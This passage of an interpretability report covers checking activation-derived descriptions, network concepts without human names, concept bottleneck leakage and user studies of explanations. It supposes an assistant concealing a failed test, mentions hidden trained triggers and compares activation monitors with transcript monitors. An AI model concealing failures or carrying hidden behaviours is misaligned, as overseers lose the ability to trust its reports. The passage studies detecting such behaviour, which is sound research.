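3. **Compare with a reader who has only the transcript.** If that reader also suspects concealment, the verbaliser may have made the same inference, and the description adds little.
4. **Look at similar cases where the claim should be false.** Use conversations in which the assistant openly reported a failed test. If their descriptions mention concealment just as often, the phrase is a habit of the verbaliser.
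5. **Turn the claim into a prediction.** If the assistant is concealing the failure, it might report it more often when the user can see the test log anyway. Another option is to edit the description, steer the model with the difference, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size.
6. **Find evidence from a different method.** A probe, an attribution graph or a search of the training data can support the claim. A second NLA with the same warm start is less independent, because it may have learned the same habits.
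7. **Do not treat a missing claim as an acquittal.** Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators might do this. The information could be in another layer or at a token that nobody read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it.

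## When the network's concept has no ready human name

A label can be wrong because the language has no word for what the network detects. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*). Suppose a unit responds only to light blue. An English speaker who sees the images that activate it most strongly may label it "blue", and the label will seem right until someone tests the unit on dark blue. Adding "light" fixes this label, but other concepts might take a whole paragraph to describe, or nobody may know how to describe them at all.

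### Whether networks have such concepts

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that most methods would miss concepts that have no ready human name. Probes need labels, and Network Dissection needs a list of concepts. Even when a method needs neither, researchers often judge it by whether people can name what it finds. Researchers mostly find familiar concepts, as this would lead us to expect, so their findings are only weak evidence that networks contain no others.

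Pierucci and colleagues also give a counting argument. If a layer has *N* possible states, there are 2*ᴺ* ways to divide the states into two groups, because each state can go into either group. Ten states allow 1,024 divisions, and a real layer has so many states that most divisions have no short description. But they acknowledge that most divisions are also arbitrary and that the network doesn't use them. The argument shows that unnamed concepts are possible, but not whether trained networks have any.

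Evidence from chess is mixed on whether a network's concepts match human ones. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones.

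The deeper representations have been described as "alien", which may be right. But the deeper layers might instead have finished using the human concepts, or might store them in a form that is harder to read. Low probe accuracy on familiar concepts doesn't show what else a layer encodes.

### Teaching the concept to people

One response is to teach people the concept through examples, without naming it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with four of the world's best chess players.

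The researchers first looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that could explain its plans. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and chooses the one it rates best. For each position, the researchers compared this line of play with worse ones and looked for a direction in which the activations were stronger at every step of the best line. They preferred directions that use few units.

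Suppose a layer has two units. Two successive positions on the best line give the activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the corresponding positions on a worse line give (1, 1) and (2, 5). The direction (1, 0) qualifies because its strengths are 3 and 4 on the best line and only 1 and 2 on the worse one. The direction (0, 1) does not qualify because its strength at the second step is 2 on the best line and 5 on the worse one.

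To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They found other positions where the same direction favoured AlphaZero's plan, and used some of them to train an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in such positions. A useful concept should improve its play on the remaining positions, and by more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games does. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
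- **Novelty.** They recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set reconstructed it better, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%.

About 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter compares games, though, so a concept that grandmasters know but seldom get to play could also pass it.

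The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
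| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with this pattern of gains and losses it must be at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is less certain than it would be if the standard error were 0.12.

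It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers note that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted them to look for stranger moves. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions could have tested this. The experiment with the early version of AlphaZero had such a control, but the published account of the human study doesn't describe one. The puzzles used before and after the grandmasters saw the solutions may also have differed in difficulty.

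One of AlphaZero's concepts was especially hard to put into words. In one puzzle illustrating it, the grandmaster studying the concept developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. In a second puzzle, a quiet queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The researchers describe the concept as using tactics to exploit weaknesses for strategic ends, but admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterward.

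So a person may be able to learn a concept that nobody can define. This helps a chess player more than a regulator, who needs an explanation that other people can check. The method also requires a lot of time from experts who are already close to understanding the concept, and a reliable way to mark their answers.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a similar test for machine discoveries in science: whether scientists taught by the machine can solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before. This test is demanding, but better than asking whether they found the explanation convincing.

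### Giving the concept a new word

Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV and took part in the AlphaZero study, has also argued for inventing words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) treats interpretability as a communication problem between people and machines that have different concepts. When people have this problem with each other, they coin words. A good word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

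Some researchers think that using a new word for a network's concept would make them less likely to read their own expectations into it. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Calling its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

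Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in existing words might do instead of a new word, but reply that people could hardly talk about houses if they had to describe one every time, and would have no way to form words like "houseboat". They also reject the objection that the gap will close as models improve, because they expect superhuman models to widen it. They accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. This seems to me the main difficulty, because "sentiment-M" is little more than a label until someone works out what it means.

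One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents this word at the model's input. Everything else stays fixed, so the model behaves as before when the word is absent. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model scored its own answers, and researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Asking for an "extremely" good answer, with the new word in place of "good", produced effusive answers that averaged 3.8 out of 5. Asking for the opposite produced answers that averaged 3.2, including a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe. The word apparently captured part of how Gemma scores answers, including the low scores it gives refusals.

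Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went further and asked the model what its new words meant. They tested each answer by replacing the word with the model's description and checking whether the description changed the model's behaviour in the same way.

One word stood for single-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms of that word, Gemma included "lack". The researchers then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. An English speaker would be unlikely to guess this meaning. A language model also writes the generated descriptions in the previous two sections, so readers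 could misunderstand its words there too.

Across seven simple concepts, the trained words closed 92% of the gap on average. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83%, and the best single synonyms closed 39%. But a description can pass this test without being accurate. The description for "wrong answers" closed 127% of the gap, more than the trained word did. It described random words, misspellings and refusals, which produce wrong answers but don't define "wrong" well.

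People also chose nearly all of these concepts beforehand. That makes the descriptions easy to check, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model could explain a concept that was new to the researchers.

When a concept already has a name, an ordinary instruction can work as well as a trained word. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained one word for short answers and another for answers suitable for children. For short answers, an instruction in plain English closed 94.8% of the gap, compared with 95.5% for the word. For child-friendly answers, the instruction did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%. Using both words together reduced the words' scores to 84.5% and 23.4%, although combining concepts is supposed to be one benefit of having words for them. Hewitt and colleagues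 had more success with combinations, especially when they trained the words in a wider variety of prompts.

More recent work uses new words to control models without trying to understand them. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained a word to stand for a harmful trait, then trained the model on harmful examples that all included the word. In several tests, removing the word afterwards left users with no easy way to trigger the trait, though the method failed for flattery and harassment.

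### Building the network from human concepts

The opposite approach makes the network use human concepts from the start. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people have chosen, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone.

Suppose a model scores animals for stripes (*s*) and hooves (*h*), each from 0 to 1, and then computes:

- zebra = *s* + *h*
- tiger = *s* + (1 − *h*)
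- horse = (1 − *s*) + *h*

A photograph of a horse behind a fence gets *s* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8. The totals are 1.7 for zebra, 1.1 for tiger and 0.9 for horse, so the model outputs "zebra". A person who sees that the fence caused the high stripe score can set *s* to 0. The totals then become 0.8 for zebra, 0.2 for tiger and 1.8 for horse, and the output changes to "horse". An ordinary network doesn't give users a list of concept scores to correct.

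Relying on only these two concepts limits the model's accuracy. If it also has to recognise donkeys, it can't tell them from horses, because both have hooves and no stripes. With equal numbers of horses and donkeys, it can get only half of them right. More concepts would help, but someone has to think of them and label the examples. Many designs therefore also give the final step information from the image that doesn't pass through the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this information can substantially reduce their performance.

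The missing information can also get through the concept scores themselves, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the model learns to give horses a stripes score of 0.1 and donkeys a score of 0.2. A reader would take both scores to mean "no stripes", but the final step can use the difference to tell the animals apart. The explanation is then misleading, even though the model is right every time.

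*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that leakage can also make corrections harmful. If a person looks at the donkey and changes its stripes score from 0.2 to 0, the correction is accurate, but it removes the only sign that the animal is a donkey, and the model may now answer "horse".

*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage by comparing each predicted concept with its true value:

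leakage = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*, *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)/*H*(*y*)).

Here *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer, *I*(*ĉ*, *y*) is how much of it the predicted score *ĉ* removes, and *I*(*c*, *y*) is how much the true value *c* removes. Among horses and donkeys, the true value of "stripes" is always 0, so it removes no uncertainty, while the predicted score removes all of it. The leakage is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value.

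A model can have a low leakage score without relying on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one of them, ECBM, had almost no leakage (0.0017, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the others). ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would do little to improve its predictions.

Another test is to retrain the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the "stripes" label is no longer related to stripes. A model that depends on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its design passed this test, while an alternative, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

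Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the code in the donkey example, but the model again gets only half of the horses and donkeys right. Rounding also hides the difference between a confident score and a doubtful one. To regain accuracy, *concept embedding models* represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that this tends to make leakage worse. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) supports this with tests on a dataset of bird photographs. Probes trained on the full lists identified the bird more accurately than probes trained on the visible concept scores, by 5.3 or 16.3 percentage points depending on the setting.

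### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that for important decisions people should use models they can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she argues that adding explanations afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause serious harm in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

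This would be a hard choice if such models were much less accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) suggests that they probably don't have to be, and states that most people never try to build them. It recommends always aiming for an interpretable model as accurate as the opaque one, and suggests that high-stakes decisions may never require an opaque model.

The argument is strongest when a few meaningful facts, such as a patient's age and test results, are enough for a good prediction. It is harder to apply to photographs. The final step of a concept bottleneck model is easy to read, but an ordinary neural network usually still produces the concept scores, and these can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. The argument also does not help someone who has to audit an existing language model.

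The bottleneck also makes discovery harder. A chess program that could choose moves using only a list of human concepts might never have found the plans that surprised the grandmasters, or it might have found them through leakage and represented them under misleading names.

### Noticing a poor fit

The simplest warning sign is a label that fails on new examples. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines features from sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature had the automatic label "references to coffee" but also activated on "coffin". With that feature suppressed, the model continued a sentence about a funeral using words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, activated just as readily on the exposure setting of a camera.

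These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such errors are. Ronge and colleagues also found features that matched their labels well, including one that responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. But the failures suggest testing features on other meanings of the same word, words with similar spelling, and the same idea in different words or another language, all of which help separate the concept from the word.

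A concept may be familiar to people even if the first label for it fails. "Words containing *coff*" describes the first feature quite well, and "the word *exposure*" describes the second. A sensible first step is to try a better label and test it on new examples. If every new label needs another list of exceptions, the feature may combine several concepts or follow a distinction that people don't make.

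Pierucci and colleagues suggest a way to recognise the last case. Researchers can find the same direction again in new data, and changing it has the same specific effect each time, but attempts to describe it keep giving different answers. The direction is then a well-established part of the network, but its meaning is unknown.

A label can also be accurate but incomplete, as "stripes" was for the donkeys. To test for this, a practitioner can take inputs that people would label identically and check whether differences in the activation still predict the network's answer. If they do, the activation carries information missing from the label. That information may only be a matter of degree, such as how clearly the stripes are visible, so the next step is to compare the inputs that have the highest activations with those that have the lowest.

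If none of this produces a good label, the direction can keep a neutral name, such as "feature 14711", along with examples and a record of how changing it affects the network. A neutral name is less satisfying to read than a descriptive label like "exposure to hazards", but readers won't mistake it for an explanation.

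## Testing whether non-specialists can use the explanation

The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on who receives it. In Samek and Müller's medical example, a patient might need only a simple statement, such as that their blood sugar is too high, while a doctor might want to know about an unusual relation between several blood values. A regulator would look for patterns across many patients. A developer who wants to improve the model needs every detail, including the evidence against the model's answer.

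Samek and Müller suggest giving ordinary users coarse heatmaps that leave out some information, which could help them trust the technology. They add that an explanation usually makes people feel better even if they don't know enough to use it to check the answer. That is probably true, so a patient who is satisfied with an explanation may not have understood any of it.

### Liking, predicting and deciding

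A study can measure whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them predict what the model will do, or whether it helps them make better decisions, including rejecting the model's answer when it is wrong. An explanation that does well on one measure may do poorly on the others.

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) reports a study in which 98 people checked the answers of a network that reads handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them. Half of the answers were wrong. Each digit came with three training images of the class the network had chosen. One group saw the training images most similar to the digit, while the other saw images typical of the class, which make a misread digit stand out. The second group judged 70% of the answers correctly, compared with 65% for the first, and was faster.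 But the groups' ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

High ratings can also come from beginners, who can judge whether an explanation is pleasant to read but can hardly know what it leaves out. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a study of 20 users, beginners rated a tool's explanations as useful, accurate and trustworthy, while experts were more critical, especially about completeness.

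### Recognising and naming a concept

The simplest tests ask whether people can see what the examples of a concept have in common. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, used three such tests to compare their image classifier, LCBM, with an earlier one, BotCL. Both classifiers learn their own concepts without labels. Each of the 72 participants answered 18 questions of three kinds:

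- Spot the intruder: find the one image out of five that does not belong to the concept.
- Complete the set: look at four images of a concept and choose another one that belongs with them. The wrong options come from the same model's other concepts.
- Name the concept: describe a set of images in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

Answering "none" counted as a mistake in the first two tasks. The researchers scored the participants' names by how similar they were, using a language model that turns phrases with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. People did better with LCBM's concepts, and the largest differences were 25% on intruders, 64% on completing sets and 0.35 on the similarity of names.

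A participant can find the intruder without understanding the concept. In one of the study's examples, the intruder was the only bird and also the only animal with a black coat, so either difference was enough to identify it. This may be why people spotted almost all of the intruders in ACE's clusters but often disagreed about what to call the clusters.

Agreement on names can mislead too. If everyone calls every concept "animal", they agree perfectly, but the names don't distinguish the concepts. *ConEx* (2026), which had 58 participants, therefore also measures how similar the names for *different* concepts of the same class are. In another of its tasks, people match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and may choose up to three. Three random picks would include the right one 60% of the time, so the score has to allow for guessing.

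### Predicting the model on new inputs

None of these tasks shows whether people understand the model any better. A more direct test is *simulatability*, which means how well a person can predict the model's answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this for six heatmap methods, with 1,150 people recruited online:

1. Assign each person to a single group, so that nobody carries over what they learned from another explanation.
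2. Show everyone five images with the model's answers. One group also sees the explanations, and another sees only the answers. A control group sees heatmaps of visually striking areas, which have nothing to do with the model.
3. Show seven new images without answers or explanations, and ask what the model will say.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice.
5. Divide the accuracy of the group with explanations by that of the group without.

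The explanations disappear in step 3 because they might give the answer away. In the task with huskies and wolves, the model was wrong about half of the images, so people could not do well just by recognising the animals. The table shows how the researchers scored Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heatmaps:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
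| Accuracy with Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Ratio | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.34 |

The average ratio is 1.34, which is the heatmap score that the CRAFT paper later compared its method with. Ratios from different tasks are hard to compare, because the highest possible ratio depends on how well people do without help. In the last session with huskies, people without explanations were right 62.9% of the time, so the ratio could not exceed 1.59. On a task with two kinds of leaf, they were right 78.6% of the time, which lowered the limit to 1.27.

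Three of the six methods significantly helped with huskies and three with leaves, but only one, SmoothGrad, helped with both. None helped people predict when a network would confuse two species of fox. The irrelevant heatmaps slightly lowered accuracy on huskies (a ratio of 0.95) but not on leaves (1.02). These results are only weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

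A common automatic measure of faithfulness removes the highlighted pixels and records how far the model's score falls. It did not predict which methods helped people. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on foxes because they show where to look but not what matters there. CRAFT's explanations did not help people with the foxes either, even though concepts should supply that missing information.

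People can also make such predictions from a concept described in words. In *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025), participants read a description of the questions that a question-answering system could handle, then predicted whether it would answer each of 20 new ones. The majority's prediction was right for 16. This probably overstates how well individuals did. If 15 people are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 79% of the time. The researchers had also chosen only questions that fitted the concept. Some mistakes arose because ChatGPT, which put the concept into words, described it inexactly.

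### How many concepts people can handle

Network Dissection compares units with 1,197 concepts, far more than anyone could consider at once. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested shorter lists on 125 people with little knowledge of machine learning. Participants looked at a photograph and marked which of the listed concepts they could see in it. The software added up the evidence for each of four kinds of scene, and participants guessed which one the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each kind of scene instead of concepts.

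| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people noticed | Accuracy at predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column assumes that people chose the scene best supported by their own marks. Guessing would give 25%. Concepts were hardly better than example images, even though the researchers used only photographs where marking the concepts correctly would lead to the model's answer.

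The participants then chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64, so Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32. But this limit is based on what participants preferred, and they missed more than a quarter of the concepts even when the list had only eight.

### Working with the model

People who can predict a model's output may still make poor decisions when using it. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied how people make decisions with concept bottleneck models. In the lay study, 104 people, mostly university staff or students, each played 15 games of Blackjack. A model suggested moves in every game except the first, and its concepts included the player's card total and the dealer's first card. Blackjack has a known best move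 for each situation, so the researchers could score every decision.

They used two versions of the model. One suggested the best move 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3%. The table shows how often the players chose the best move:

| What players saw | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

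Without a model, players chose the best move 74.4% of the time. Seeing the concepts improved their decisions, though the evidence is not strong (*p* = 0.042 on a one-sided test). With the more accurate model, they would have done even better by copying every suggestion.

Some players could also change the concept scores and see how this affected the model's suggestion. Only 23 of the 52 who had this option used it, and their decisions did not improve significantly. They agreed with the model more often afterwards, which Furby and colleagues regard as a possible sign of over-trust. However, players agreed with the more accurate model only about 80% of the time, so many may have trusted it too little. Distinguishing over-trust from under-trust requires separate agreement rates for correct and incorrect suggestions.

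In the expert study, 12 dermatology clinicians each diagnosed skin conditions in ten photographs. The model's first answer was right for seven of the photographs, which accounted for 84 of the 120 diagnoses. The clinicians agreed with the model's first answer 93 times, so they must have agreed with at least 9 of the 36 wrong answers.

When clinicians changed a concept score, they agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time, close to its accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing the scores helped clinicians decide how far to trust the model. But the clinicians chose when to change a score, and may have done so mostly when they already doubted the answer.

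Concept explanations can also make people reject right answers. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) analysed cases in which a model identified a bird correctly but got some of its concepts wrong. The results suggest that these errors can lead to such rejections, and that letting people correct the concepts may reduce them. For example, a person who sees "red wings" listed for a bird with brown wings has a sensible reason to doubt the model, even if it has the species right.

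### Over-reliance

*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's answers when they are wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured it in a series of studies with 950 people who had little experience of machine learning. In one task, people saw a model's prediction for a photograph of a bird and an explanation of it, then judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanation.

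They tested Grad-CAM and three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small image patches. ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with typical patches from its training images, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

| Explanation | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
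| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Suppose a model identifies 80 of 100 birds correctly. At the Grad-CAM rates, people would accept about 58 of the correct predictions and 13 of the incorrect ones. About 81% of the predictions they accepted would be correct, compared with 80% if they accepted everything, and they would reject about 22 correct predictions.

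In a second task, people saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was right. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's own prediction was right. When the model was wrong, which is when people most need help from an explanation, they chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

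People still wanted explanations, even though the explanations barely helped them find mistakes. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE used fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and did not present prototypes the way the models use them. The criticism is fair for the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results, but it does not explain why people believed so many wrong predictions when shown Grad-CAM explanations.

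Written explanations have a similar problem. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people answered a question before seeing an AI's suggestion. Among people without AI experience who saw a written explanation, 76.7% of those whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer. But when the AI was wrong, 73.3% switched too. People with AI experience were harder to persuade and switched to a right answer only 51.1% of the time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that people followed an AI's predictions more often when they came with a neutral explanation than when they came alone.

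Some studies find harm, but *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an experiment on stock prices in which explanations helped people estimate whether a model's outputs were correct. It concludes that the effects of explanations vary and can run counter to how well the system performs.

### What people want to ask

A fixed explanation answers only the question its designer had in mind. According to Paterakis and colleagues, decision-makers want to know why one factor matters more than another, what would change the prediction, and whether they can trust the data. A list of concepts with importance scores does not show whether the data can be trusted.

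People also seem to care whether the explanation itself is right. Ramaswamy and colleagues let participants choose how many concepts they wanted and showed them how often each version correctly accounted for the model's predictions. Some put correctness above everything else, while others decided that a small gain was not worth a longer list. Most explanations don't include this figure, so users can't weigh correctness against length.

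Paterakis and colleagues propose an AI agent that answers users' questions in ordinary language. A fluent answer can still be wrong, and the wording of a question can influence the answer, as seen with activation oracles. Conversational explanations therefore need the same tests as heatmaps.

### Tools for language models

Studies of newer tools often recruit people who already know the field. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports a study of 12 computer science students, all of whom had taken part in research on language models. The tool they tried helps users find and test the features of a sparse autoencoder. After 20 minutes of training, the students looked for a feature related to "negative emotions" and then explored a topic of their own. They rated every part of the tool above 4 out of 5, but the study did not compare it with another tool. Li and colleagues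 acknowledge that beginners might have difficulties that this study could not reveal.

No published trial appears to have tested whether non-specialists predict a language model's behavior better, or make better decisions, with text translated from its activations. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts tools of this kind for non-experts, reports that earlier research had not addressed whether non-experts can use them productively. The closest earlier example it found was an interactive article about Patchscopes that let readers explore fixed examples but not their own prompts. Evaluations of natural language autoencoders have mostly used other language models as readers, including the judges in Bazzani and Mossing's tests.

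A language model is a poor substitute for a patient or a juror because it can process hundreds of descriptions without tiring and may account for the invented details common in generated text. A member of the public who reads that a model is "concealing the failed test" may take it as a confession. Results for written explanations suggest that people without AI experience would be especially easy to persuade, though nobody has tested this with text generated from activations.

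A trial should compare people who read the descriptions with people who read only the conversation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that a monitor with access to activations can outperform a transcript-based monitor only when the conversation lacks the relevant information, such as a secret the model learned in training.

### A minimum test before public use

Such a test can be cheap to run. Kim, Meister and colleagues paid $70 for a study with 50 people, though designing the task took much more effort. But 50 people may be too few, because the standard deviation of people's scores in their studies was often 25 percentage points or more. At 25 points, a study needs about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement. Three groups of that size would cost about $420 at the same rate.

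1. **Recruit the people who will receive the explanation.** If it is for patients, test patients, and report how many participants have a technical background.
2. **Use three groups.** One sees only the model's answer, one also sees the real explanation, and one sees an equally fluent explanation taken from a different case. If the last two groups do equally well, the content of the explanation isn't helping.
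3. **Include enough mistakes.** Some of the model's answers should be wrong, and some right answers should come with wrong concepts. Don't tell participants which are which.
4. **Test prediction without the explanation.** After some practice, ask people what the model will answer on new inputs.
5. **Test decisions, and report right and wrong answers separately.** Suppose people accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones without an explanation. If the figures rise to 90% and 75% with one, people have mainly become more trusting. If they change to 80% and 40%, people have become better at spotting mistakes.
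6. **Set the pass mark beforehand.** A reasonable one is that people with the explanation accept clearly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. Ratings of trust and satisfaction should not count towards it.
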